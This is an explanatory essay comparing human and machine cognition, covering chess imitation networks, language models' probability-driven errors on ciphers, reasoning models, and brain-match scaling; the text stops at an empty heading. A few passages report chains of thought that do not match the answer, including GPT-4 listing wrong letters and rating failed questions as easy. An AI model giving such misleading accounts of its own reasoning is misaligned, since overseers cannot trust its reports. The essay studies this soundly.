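Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained Allie to predict how long a person would think about each move, and its predictions correlated with the actual times at 0.70. They then let Allie search for longer in positions where it predicted a person would think for longer. Against opponents rated about 2500, this version performed at a rating of 2528, while a version that spread the same total amount of search evenly over all positions reached only 2318. Allocating search according to predicted human thinking time made the program's search more effective, which suggests that strong players use their thinking time efficiently.

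### Human concepts in a program that never saw human games

A system trained to win could share people's ideas about chess even where it chooses different moves. Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). For positions from 100,000 recorded games, they calculated the values of many human concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how freely the pieces can move. They tested whether a weighted sum of AlphaZero's internal activity could predict these values. Tang and colleagues describe the study as finding evidence of human concepts in a program that had no human guidance.

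This is evidence that AlphaZero's representations converged with people's, even though its training objective did not involve people. But many of these concepts describe facts that matter for winning. A program that ignored how freely its pieces could move would probably play badly. AlphaZero could therefore share such concepts with people and still use them differently. The method also shows only that the information is present, not that AlphaZero uses it to choose a move.

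In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched instead for concepts that people lack. They report that AlphaZero's games contain features missing from human games. They extracted new concepts from the program's internal activity and chose positions to illustrate them. Four of the world's top grandmasters then learned from studying these positions. AlphaZero is trained to evaluate the current position accurately, and Schut and colleagues see this objective as one difference between the program and the grandmasters.

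AlphaZero's knowledge therefore goes beyond what people had found, but people can learn at least part of it. The study cannot show how much, because it covered only concepts that a simple linear method could detect.

### Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues applied imitation to a much wider range of behaviour. They further trained Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which record more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In a typical task, a participant repeatedly chooses between two options and learns from the rewards. The resulting model, Centaur, learned to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far.

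In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted choices well when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task, altered the task's structure or used a kind of task that was not in its training data. They reported that the additional training made the model's internal activity more similar to human brain activity.

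Critics have questioned whether this makes Centaur a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a test of short-term memory in which people can usually repeat about seven digits. Centaur could repeat as many as 256. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of some tasks with an instruction to always choose the option labelled J, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions.

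The memory test shows that Centaur lacks a basic human limit, even though it learned from people who have it. This does not make its predictions in the original experiments less accurate. The changed instructions are a more direct challenge, because a person who understood them would have behaved differently. Centaur may partly rely on regularities in the sequence of choices, such as people's tendency to repeat a choice that has just earned a reward. If so, it could predict a participant's choices well without representing the task as the participant did.

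The brain result doesn't settle the matter, because it is evidence about representations, not about procedure.

### From the same choices to the same procedure

Training a system on human behaviour clearly makes it behave more like a person, including in the mistakes it makes. The evidence that it also makes the system use the same procedure as a person is much weaker, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't. Allie, for instance, predicts that a person will think for a long time about a difficult move, but it uses no more computation to make that prediction than to predict an instant reply.

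To study how Maia-2 imitates players of different strengths, Tang and colleagues measured how well a weighted sum of its internal activity could recover Stockfish's evaluation of a position. Before the network took the players' ratings into account, the evaluation was equally easy to recover whatever the rating. Afterwards, it was harder to recover, especially when the network was predicting a weak player's moves. The rating did not have this effect on how easily simple facts could be recovered, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen.

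Tang and colleagues suggest that Maia-2 may be adjusting for human imperfection. If so, it first evaluates the position better than the player would and then predicts that player's move. A weak player presumably has no better evaluation to set aside. This difference resembles Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting an error and making it. However, the better evaluation might still be present after the adjustment, in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

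An experiment could test this by directly altering Maia-2's early evaluation of the position. If Maia-2 predicts a weak player's mistake by first finding the better move, disrupting that evaluation should also disrupt the prediction. If it has instead learned the player's faulty way of judging the position, it should still be able to predict the mistake.

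## Language models' errors before and after training for reasoning

Chess networks such as Maia and Leela have different objectives from the start. Language models allow a before-and-after comparison, because developers first train them to predict text and then train many of them further to reach correct answers. If the training objective determines a system's errors, a language model's errors should show recognisable effects of next-word prediction, and the later training should weaken those effects.

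McCoy and colleagues explain a system by the problem that shaped it. In 2023, they used this approach to predict that a language model's accuracy would depend on how often the task appears in internet text, how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text and, less reliably, how probable the input is. They expected this even for tasks such as reversing a list of words, where a rule determines the correct answer regardless of how probable it is.

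### How a probable word beats the correct one

The cipher rot-13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers, moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet. Suppose a message decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In the cipher, "owl" is written "bjy", and the far more ordinary word "own" is written "bja", which differs by one letter.

As in the example of "dime" and "time", a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly may prefer the more common word. If the coded letters favour "owl" by only 10 to 1, while "own" is 100 times as probable after these words, Bayes' rule gives:

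odds of "owl" against "own" = (10 / 1) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 10

The model gives "owl" a probability of 1 in 11 and writes "own". If more practice with the cipher raised the evidence from the letters to 1,000 to 1, the odds would become 10 to 1 in favour of "owl", and the model would correctly write "owl". If the model had learned nothing about the cipher, the letters would favour neither word, and it would write something probable.

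GPT-4's errors fit this account. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, changed one word in each to an unlikely one, and encoded the result. When decoding these sentences, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the original word more often than the correct, unlikely one. GPT-4, for example, wrote "own" instead of "owl". GPT-4 could hardly decode text shifted by 10 places, and its answers there were much further from the correct text. It decoded a sentence about a university professor who had founded a newspaper as the opening of "To be or not to be".

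The probability of the input should matter less, because a model that has learned a rule can apply it to inputs that were not in its training data. It should matter a great deal where no rule exists. For example, no rule links a person's name to their date of birth, and GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the public figures mentioned most on websites and 23% of those mentioned least. The difference was smaller for encoding sentences in rot-13, where GPT-4 got 21% of probable sentences right and 11% of improbable ones. On three other tasks, the probability of the input had no significant effect on GPT-4's accuracy.

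### The 2023 experiments

The experiments covered eleven tasks, including ciphers, counting, sorting, multiplication and Pig Latin, a children's code that turns "frog" into "ogfray". For several tasks, McCoy and colleagues prepared three sets of sentences. The first set was 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the third, they shuffled the words of the second set, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

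GPT-4 decoded 51% of the rot-13 messages when the answer was a news sentence and 13% when it was a shuffled one. It put reversed lists of words back in order 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one. When it had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, its accuracy fell from 83% on probable sentences to 2% on improbable ones. A person would use the same steps for both kinds of sentence.

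In a journal version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped...*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The probability of the answer had a significant effect in nearly every combination of model and task. One exception was Gemini on ciphers, where it got every answer wrong.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) interprets these tendencies as reflecting the specific objective that the models were trained on. But in the journal version of their study, McCoy and colleagues point out that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on tasks it has met more often. A network trained to fill in missing words in the middle of a sentence might make the same errors. The experiments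 therefore show that training affects how the models behave, but not that predicting the *next* word in particular is responsible.

The sensitivity can also be useful. A decoder that sometimes misreads a letter does better on ordinary messages if it considers which words are likely, because it can then correct its own errors. On a shuffled sentence, the same habit is useless or harmful. Any error-prone system that mostly decodes ordinary messages should adopt it, whatever its objective, so one would also expect these results from boundedness.

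### Common and rare versions of one task

Difficulty could explain some of these gaps, since a shuffled sentence might be harder to handle for reasons unrelated to its probability. To rule out difficulty as the explanation for the effect of task frequency, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of equally complex tasks that differ in how common they are.

| Task for GPT-4 | Common version | Rare version |
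|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 3: 76% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Join letters from a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Write a sentence in Pig Latin | Commonest variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 x + 32: 33% | 7/5 x + 31: 0% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The shift of 3 is common because Julius Caesar used it, and authors who explain ciphers use the same shift because he did.

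The two cipher tasks are equally difficult in a strong sense. Changing one number in a program that decodes a shift of 3 makes it decode a shift of 2, so every general solution to one task corresponds to a solution to the other. In convergence theories' terms, the tasks have the same constraint strength. GPT-4's accuracy still differed by 74 percentage points between them, so it either had not learned the general solution or did not use it. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it may have had a more general method, but its accuracy still peaked at 13, the most common shift.

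References to alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in internet text as references to reverse alphabetical order, but references to ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% of the time in descending order, so reversing the direction does not in itself make sorting much harder for the model.

GPT-4's accuracy at counting correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in text (0.84) than with the number's size (0.70). Size is the most obvious measure of difficulty, since counting 80 words takes more steps than counting 40, but GPT-4 was better at counting to 100 than to many smaller, rarer numbers. This is evidence against using a task's formal complexity to predict where a language model will fail, but not against the contravariance principle, which concerns how many systems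 can do a task rather than which inputs a given system gets wrong.

The pairs separate complexity from frequency, but frequency is a property of the training data rather than the objective. GPT-4's objective was the same for both members of every pair. If people had written as much about shifts of 2 as about shifts of 3, GPT-4 would presumably have been equally accurate on both with the same objective.

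### What people would do on the same tests

McCoy and colleagues did not test people, so they say they cannot make strong claims about whether these errors set models apart from people. They suspect that people show most of the same effects to a lesser degree, because people have to do many different things and can keep track of an explicit procedure.

Some of the errors look quite human. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Edward Gibson and colleagues showed people sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter", and many took this one to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect that people who decoded the message about the bridge would also often write "own". Other studies they mention found that people do better on a task they have practised than on a similar new one, and that bilingual people who learn a kind of sum in one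 language do it better in that language.

Some pairs of tasks are better than others for testing whether GPT-4 differs from people. People recite the alphabet forwards, so they would probably sort words more slowly in reverse order, and GPT-4's lower score on that task is weak evidence of a difference. The cipher shifts are a better test, because a person who can decode a shift of 3 but not a shift of 2 would be very strange.

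Comparing GPT-4 with a human baseline would require some care, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and gaps in accuracy tend to shrink as a group gets better at a task. Suppose people decoded 95% of the probable messages and 80% of the shuffled ones. Their gap would be 15 points, compared with GPT-4's 38. Their odds of decoding a message correctly would be 19 to 1 for probable messages and 4 to 1 for shuffled ones. The ratio of those odds is nearly 5, which is fairly similar to GPT-4's ratio of 7.

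People and models would also have to be tested under comparable conditions. GPT-4 answered at once, without writing out any steps, so it might be fairly compared with people who decode in their heads under time pressure. People with pencil and paper would be a better match for a model that writes out its reasoning. Comparing the errors themselves would also help, because the same wrong words in the same messages would be much better evidence of resemblance than an equal number of mistakes.

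### Training models to reach correct answers

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples of reasoning models, which write a long passage of working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes how developers first train a large network to predict text from the web, then use reinforcement learning to increase the reward its own writing earns, for instance by reaching a correct final answer.

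Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the same problem and two of them end with the right number. Training makes those two more probable and the other six less probable. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a setting in which the reward depends only on the final output, so the intermediate steps are not directly rewarded or penalised. This objective is closer to Leela's than to Maia's, because it rewards success whether or not a person would have solved the problem the same way. But a reasoning model starts from a network that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas Leela started from random play.

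The second stage may therefore change less than it seems to. The same paper cites earlier experiments as evidence that the main features behind reasoning arise during next-word prediction, and that reinforcement learning mostly selects and sharpens them. Suppose a model decoding text shifted by 12 letters applies the rule letter by letter in 5% of its attempts and writes a likely-sounding sentence in the rest. Rewarding correct answers could raise the 5% to 95% without teaching the model anything new about ciphers.

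### What changed in o1 and what did not

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated some of the experiments with o1-preview, which OpenAI had released that September. The greatest improvement was on rare tasks. GPT-4 had joined the second letters of words correctly 3% of the time. o1-preview did so 99.9% of the time, and joined first letters correctly 100% of the time. On all five pairs of tasks, o1-preview scored about the same on the common version and the rare one.

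Scores that close to 100% leave no room for a difference to appear, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the pairs harder. When o1 had to sort words that all began with "i", which forced it to compare later letters, it was substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. They also had it decode improbable sentences shifted by 13 and by 12 letters. It was more accurate with 13, the more common shift, whereas its accuracy on probable sentences was about the same for both.

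The Bayesian account implies that pattern. Suppose the letters favour the correct word by 1,000 to 1 for the common shift and 50 to 1 for the rare one. If the correct word is also more probable, the model gets it right under both shifts. If a wrong word is 100 times as probable as the correct one, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the correct word for the common shift but 2 to 1 against it for the rare one.

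o1 was still sensitive to the probability of the answer in all four tasks where this was tested. On cipher messages, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. GPT-4 scored far lower, at 13% and 51%, but its gap was no larger. The odds of a correct answer were about 13 times as high for the most probable answers as for the least probable with o1, and about 7 times as high with GPT-4. With around 100 messages in each group, chance could account for the difference between 13 and 7, but these figures are no evidence that training for reasoning reduced this effect.

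OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users but reported its length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model writes. That length gave McCoy and colleagues a second measure of difficulty, which works even when accuracy is nearly perfect. In all four tasks, o1 tended to write more before giving an improbable answer. It also wrote far more for the rare versions of the cipher and letter-joining tasks, though not for the other three pairs.

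McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways in which the sensitivity to probable text could survive. The model still generates its chain of thought as text, so probable words may displace correct ones there. It may also compare several lines of reasoning and prefer the one that ends in a plausible sentence. They consider the results consistent with their approach, since o1 was trained both on a reasoning objective and, probably, on a great deal of next-word prediction. The results do fit, but almost any mixture of improvement and persistence would have fit too. A sharper prediction would specify how quickly the effect should fade as developers add more reinforcement learning.

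Much stronger models have since replaced o1-preview and might well score close to 100% on all of these lists. To look for the same effects in them, a researcher would need to use longer messages and less familiar rules, or rely on the amount of text that the models write.

### Reasoning length and human solving time

People take longer over harder problems, so the length of a model's chain of thought can also be compared with the time people take. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) found that the number of tokens a model wrote predicted how long people took across seven kinds of reasoning task. This held both for problems within a task and for differences between tasks.

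A reasoning model itself does more work on the problems that take people longer, and nobody trained it to match their timing. This makes it a closer parallel to human thinking than the chess program Allie's predictions of how long people will think.

Still, almost any step-by-step method will need more steps for a longer sum. A correlation between human and model effort is evidence of a shared method only if other plausible methods would have ranked the problems differently. For example, trial division and Fermat's method can each quickly factor some numbers that take the other much longer, so you could tell from solving times which one someone was using. Problems chosen this way would make a far stricter test than a mixture of easy and hard ones.

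Timing people on the same cipher messages would show whether o1's extra effort on improbable answers comes from its training or is something it shares with people. A person who decodes letter by letter and ignores the meaning would take equally long over a news sentence and a shuffled one. Someone who guesses the rest of a word from its beginning would finish the news sentence sooner, as o1 seems to have done.

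*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), by Sara Vera Marjanović, Arkil Patel and colleagues, compared R1 with human readers on sentences that people tend to misread, such as those whose grammar becomes clear only at the end. R1 wrote longer chains of thought about these sentences than about straightforward ones, so its order of difficulty partly matched that of people. But it also wrote long, repetitive passages about some simple sentences that people understand at once, so it did not distribute its effort as people do.

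### Whether the written steps do the work

GPT-4's answers had already given reason to doubt that a chain of thought records the model's procedure, even though it usually reads like a person's working. In one exchange from September 2023 that McCoy and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 explained how to decode a message with a shift of 10 and listed the first few letters one at a time. Most of the letters were wrong, and the sentence it then gave as the answer did not match them. When asked to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, it answered 1. It gave the same rating to all fifteen questions that the researchers followed up in this way, all of which it had answered incorrectly.

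Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several later experiments on models trained to reason. When Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones, the model performed no worse on a formal reasoning task. Models trained only on correct chains sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached the right solution. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to math questions.

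The last of these results is less damaging than it may sound, because 40% to 70% of the steps still had more than a minimal effect. People's working also contains repetitions and detours one could delete without changing the answer. The replacement experiment is stronger evidence, since a person who followed irrelevant working would normally go wrong. But it covered only one formal task, and the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that findings from smaller, open models may not hold for the newest commercial ones.

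Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the text they write makes a suitable answer easier to retrieve. He compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. If he is right, the written steps don't describe the model's computation, but they help it retrieve an answer in a way that resembles something people do.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He dismissed some of the earlier criticism as the result of a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete. He said that a model that solved a well-known open problem in geometry in May 2026 "is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could check its published chain of thought. OpenAI had published a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another model. Such a summary can show that the argument is valid,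 but not that the original steps resembled a person's, because people helped write it.

Correct answers are no better as evidence that a model solves a problem the way people do. Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could rely on superficial shortcuts and still do very well on visual puzzles designed to test reasoning by analogy.

### Christiano's test on models that reason

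In April 2023, in a comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Christiano proposed a test that compares a model's direct answers with those it reaches by writing out human-like steps. Reasoning models, which appeared about a year and a half later, routinely use the second method.

McCoy and colleagues give an example of GPT-4 using both methods. A pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together, and the pen costs $2 less than the pencil. When asked to explain its reasoning first, GPT-4 set up two equations and correctly answered that the pen costs 25 cents. When asked to answer first, it said $1.25. In its explanation, it correctly worked out that the pencil costs $2.25, but then wrote that 2.25 − 2 = 1.25, so the answer it had already given distorted its reasoning. By Christiano's criterion, this counts as an ability that depends on the written reasoning, though it is only one puzzle.

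On shift ciphers, prompts that told GPT-4 to work step by step made it much better at decoding but seemed to make it worse at encoding. With a shift of 13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because shifting a letter by 13 places twice returns the original letter. The benefit of working step by step therefore depended on the text GPT-4 had to produce as well as on whether the procedure was sound. A person who had mastered the procedure would benefit from writing out the steps for both encoding and decoding.

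The extra computation that comes with writing could still explain any gain. Christiano's test needs a control with equally long text but no human reasoning, and some of the studies that Quanta Magazine describes come close to this. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Together with the irrelevant chains from Kambhampati's laboratory, this shows that a model can benefit from writing before it answers without benefiting from what the words mean. So a reasoning model's higher score is not, by itself, evidence that it has copied human steps.

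Dots can replace the human reasoning steps on some tasks, but this doesn't mean that those steps never matter. Nobody has shown that a model could solve an open mathematical problem by writing dots. The content of the steps probably matters more when a later step needs a particular result from an earlier one. In the pen-and-pencil puzzle, for example, a solver needs the price of the pencil to work out the price of the pen.

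For a model to do its useful thinking by predicting people, as Christiano put it, its written steps must both cause its answer and resemble what a person would do. A model could depend entirely on its written steps and still use a method that no person would. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely over time, because it rewards any sequence of steps that ends in the right answer. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted whether such training gives models any incentive to describe their reasoning faithfully. Christiano expected human steps to lose their value as models approached perfect prediction, but training for correct answers might make them lose it much sooner and for a different reason.

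A better version of the test would give a single model three chains of thought of equal length for the same problem. One would follow the method people normally use, another would follow an equally valid method that people seldom use, and the third would be irrelevant text. If the model did better with both valid methods than with the irrelevant text, that would show that the content matters. The test would show that the model had absorbed something specifically human only if it did better with the usual human method than with the unusual one.

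### Objective, data, size and extra computation

Comparing GPT-4 with o1 does not show which change produced the improvement. OpenAI has not published the details, but the two models probably differ in their training data and perhaps in size, as well as in their objective. They also differ in how much text they write before answering. Any of these differences could explain why o1 succeeds on rare tasks. For example, if o1's training included thousands of cipher problems with many different shifts, a shift of 12 would no longer have been rare for it.

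The published results can partly test whether writing out steps explains o1's nearly equal accuracy on common and rare tasks. When prompted to write out its steps, GPT-4, which had no training for reasoning, decoded more accurately but still did best on the common shifts. Writing out steps therefore doesn't seem to be enough to explain o1's results. They might also depend on the reward for correct answers, different data, greater size, or longer and more careful working.

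To isolate the effect of the training objective, a researcher could take two copies of a network trained only to predict text and train both on the same problems with the same amount of computation. One copy would learn to predict worked solutions written by people, and the other would be rewarded for correct final answers. DeepSeek has released both a network trained to predict text and R1-Zero, a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning alone, so only the copy that learns from human solutions would still need training.

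The researcher would then give the same cipher messages to both copies and a group of people, limiting the length of the copies' working so that the two copies were about equally accurate. If the rewarded copy were less sensitive to probability than the other, the objective would be responsible, because the starting network, the problems and the computation would be the same. Whether the rewarded copy had also become more like a person would depend on how sensitive the people were.

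## Comparisons across many models of different size and skill

GPT-4 and o1 are only two models, and they differ in many ways. Other researchers compare dozens or hundreds of models. They score each model on its task and on its resemblance to people or monkeys, then check whether the two scores rise together. If hard tasks have few solutions, the most skilled models should also be the most brain-like.

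### The early correlation between skill and brain match

For several years, improving computer vision seemed to produce better models of the brain as a by-product. Evidence for this came from a 2014 study in which Yamins and colleagues compared networks with the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area that responds to objects. According to Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, a network trained only to classify objects correlated better with this area's neurons than one trained directly to predict those neurons' recorded activity.

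Researchers later set up Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that tests networks against neural and behavioural data. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier analysis in which networks' accuracy on ImageNet photographs correlated at 0.92 with how well they predicted inferotemporal responses. Yamins and Nayebi describe similar trends for hearing and language. They suspect convergent evolution is the reason, but concede that it is not obvious how strongly such correlations support this explanation.

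A high correlation between accuracy and brain score across a wide range of skill may not hold among the most skilled networks. Suppose five networks have accuracies of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and brain scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.35. The correlation is 0.92, even though the most accurate network has a lower brain score than the second most accurate. In the earlier analysis, the correlation was weaker among the most accurate networks.

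### Where the trend in vision bends

In 2023, Linsley and colleagues found that newer networks had become worse at predicting inferotemporal responses as their ImageNet accuracy improved. The pattern held for 104 networks on three sets of Brain-Score recordings and for 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys. Transformers, self-supervised networks and networks trained on extra data did no better.

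In the 2025 analysis, networks' match to neural responses on Brain-Score rose with their accuracy on ImageNet up to about 70%, then declined. At that accuracy, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the responses. Linsley and colleagues also tested hundreds of networks from a standard software library. Of these, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 (2023), matched the monkey neurons only as well as MobileNetV3 (2019).

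Part of the apparent decline may come from how the 2023 study summarises its results. It highlights the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and brain match. By definition, a Pareto front cannot slope upwards. Suppose one network scores 75% on accuracy and 0.50 on brain match, another 80% and 0.40, and a third 85% and 0.45. The second drops out because the third beats it on both measures. The remaining two suggest a trade-off, but inferring a general law from them would be rash.

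In a direct comparison, a network with 74.3% accuracy and one with 84.9% predicted the 2023 recordings about equally well. The 2025 analysis reports that the correlation between accuracy and match turns negative above 70% accuracy, but the evidence that the match stops rising is stronger than the evidence that it falls. Searching for each network's best-matching layer favours deep networks, so the search cannot explain a decline.

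The bend also does not clearly show that resemblance peaks when models reach human performance. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, but the original scoring accepts only one label, so an accuracy of 70% has no simple human equivalent.

### More than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions

The networks in these comparisons differed in size, data, objective and age, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one factor. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, reduced this problem by training over 600 networks themselves. They varied the architecture, the number of units and the number of photographs per category, from one to the full set. For each network, they measured how well it linearly predicted activity in four visual areas in monkeys, and whether it confused the same objects as primates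 do. A score of 1 is the highest that noise in the data allows.

They fitted a curve to each kind of match:

behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

neural match = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

Here C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. By these formulas, going from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations raises the neural match from 0.30 to 0.42 and the behavioural match from 0.08 to 0.39. A further thousandfold increase would add only 0.04 to the neural match but 0.21 to the behavioural match. The neural curve levels off at 0.48, while the behavioural curve approaches 1 so slowly that halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation. A perfect behavioural match is therefore an extrapolation, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

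The neural match levelled off in this study but did not decline. This may be because Gokce and Schrimpf mainly used two collections of one to two million photographs, while the Linsley studies included networks trained on internet-scale collections. Most of the 600 networks may therefore not have reached the range in which a decline occurs.

Networks trained with the self-supervised method SimCLR also improved steadily on behaviour while their neural match levelled off. For one transformer, self-supervised objectives reached a given match in fewer training steps than labels did, but all the objectives led to about the same final level. The choice of training images affected the match more than the objective did. Training on handwritten digits barely improved the match, and training on scenes improved it less than training on varied objects. Recognising digits is easy, and digits are unlike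 most of what a monkey sees, so the digit result fits the difficulty theory and the data explanation equally well.

Training data also mattered more than model size. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that researchers with ten times as much computation should use about five times as many training examples and only twice as many parameters. This partly agrees with Muttenthaler and colleagues, who found that model size made little difference to similarity judgments.

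### Making accurate networks use human features

Linsley and colleagues suspected that accurate networks match neurons poorly because they rely on the wrong parts of a picture. In the recordings they used, monkey neurons responded to faces, objects and things that often accompany faces, but the best-fitting units of a highly accurate network responded strongly to the background.

They tested this with a method called the neural harmonizer, which adds a second term to the training loss:

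loss = recognition error + λ × difference from the human map

The human map shows which parts of a picture people consider important for recognising the object. Players of an online game had marked these parts on about 200,000 photographs. The network's map shows where a small change to the picture would most affect its answer.

Six networks trained this way predicted the neurons significantly better than the best standard network did, in both brain areas recorded in one monkey and the only area recorded in the other. The six included familiar designs, so architecture was probably not the main obstacle. This result is the best evidence in these studies that a different training objective can overcome the limit on how well networks match the brain.

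The extra term also supplies the network with human answers, much like the training that taught one network to treat animal-shaped mugs as animals. The result shows that imitating people's judgments about pictures can improve the match to monkey neurons, but not which natural objective would have the same effect. The combined task is also harder in Cao and Yamins's sense, since any network that satisfies both terms also recognises objects. The added demand seems to help because primate vision also meets it. Requiring higher accuracy on ImageNet labels adds demands too, but a network can meet them by using backgrounds or even watermarks.

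### Architecture and flexible fits

Even in a controlled comparison, training may contribute little to a model's good brain score. Gokce and Schrimpf found that ResNet and EfficientNet convolutional networks matched the monkey brain fairly well before training, while transformers started much lower and needed more data to catch up. A researcher who compared the two kinds of network after brief training could mistake this initial difference for an effect of the task.

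A network may also predict the brain well because its activity has high dimensionality, meaning that it varies in many independent ways and so gives linear prediction more features to combine. If a recording site responds to curved edges, a network with 500 independent features is more likely than one with five to contain some that help predict that response, whatever the two networks learned to do. Testing the predictions on new pictures avoids rewarding memorisation but does not remove this advantage.

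Yamins and Nayebi discuss the explanation that variety alone produces high scores, citing a 2024 paper by Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner. They reply that variety alone cannot explain why the order of network layers matches the order of visual areas. If it could, the most varied layer should predict every area best.

That is a good reply to the claim that dimensionality explains everything about the match, but a weaker reply to the claim that it explains why one network scores higher than another. Two networks could both have correctly ordered layers while one has more varied activity throughout. A researcher could test the second claim by reducing the corresponding layers of all the networks to the same number of dimensions before comparing them with the brain. If the more skilled networks still matched better, dimensionality would not be the reason.

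### Larger language models predict reading times less well

The clearest reversal in language is in reading times, meaning how long people spend on each word. People read predictable words faster, so a model that predicts words as people do should also predict reading times. Unexpectedness is usually measured by surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the word. Surprisal is also the model's loss on that word in next-word prediction.

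Researchers first predict reading times from simple properties such as a word's length and its position in the sentence. They then add a language model's surprisal and measure its fit by how much the log-likelihood of the data rises. Studies up to about 2021 mostly found that better language models gave a better fit.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. Within each family, every larger model fit human reading data worse than the one before it. The trend was statistically significant in five of six tests. The data came from 181 people who read stories by pressing a key for each word, and from the eye movements of 10 people who read newspaper editorials.

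The larger models underestimated how long people spend on nouns and adjectives, and especially on names. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, by Oh and Linzen (2025), gives the example of a sentence that begins "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A model might give "Tupelo" a probability of 0.9, for a surprisal of 0.1. A reader who has never learned this fact might give it a probability of 0.001, for a surprisal of 6.9. The model would then predict fast reading of a word that slows the reader down.

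### The peak at two billion tokens

These models differed in more than size. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, used the Pythia models to separate the effect of size from that of the amount of training. These eight networks, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, learned from the same text in the same order, and their developers had saved copies throughout training.

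For most of these models, the fit was best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, and then declined until training ended at about 300 billion. Model size made no systematic difference at the peak, but by the end of training each larger model gave a worse fit than the next smaller one. When Oh and Schuler plotted the fit against how well the models predicted text, models of all sizes fell along one curve, so a model's level of performance mattered regardless of how the model had reached it.

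They also trained smaller models, some much smaller than the smallest Pythia. The smallest of these fitted reading times worse than somewhat larger ones, so a model can also have too little capacity. In 2022, they had suggested that the number of parameters might matter more than the amount of data. After the controlled comparison, they concluded that the huge amount of data was mainly responsible, because the larger models did worse only after seeing so much of it.

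Pythia's objective stayed the same throughout training, so a change of objective cannot have caused the reversal. Simple convergence does not explain it either, because predicting text to a lower loss is a harder task and led to a worse match on this measure. A version of the theory in which difficulty helps only on tasks that humans and models share explains the reversal better. Remembering the birthplaces of thousands of celebrities helps a model predict internet text, but ordinary reading does not require it.

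### Restricting memory and data

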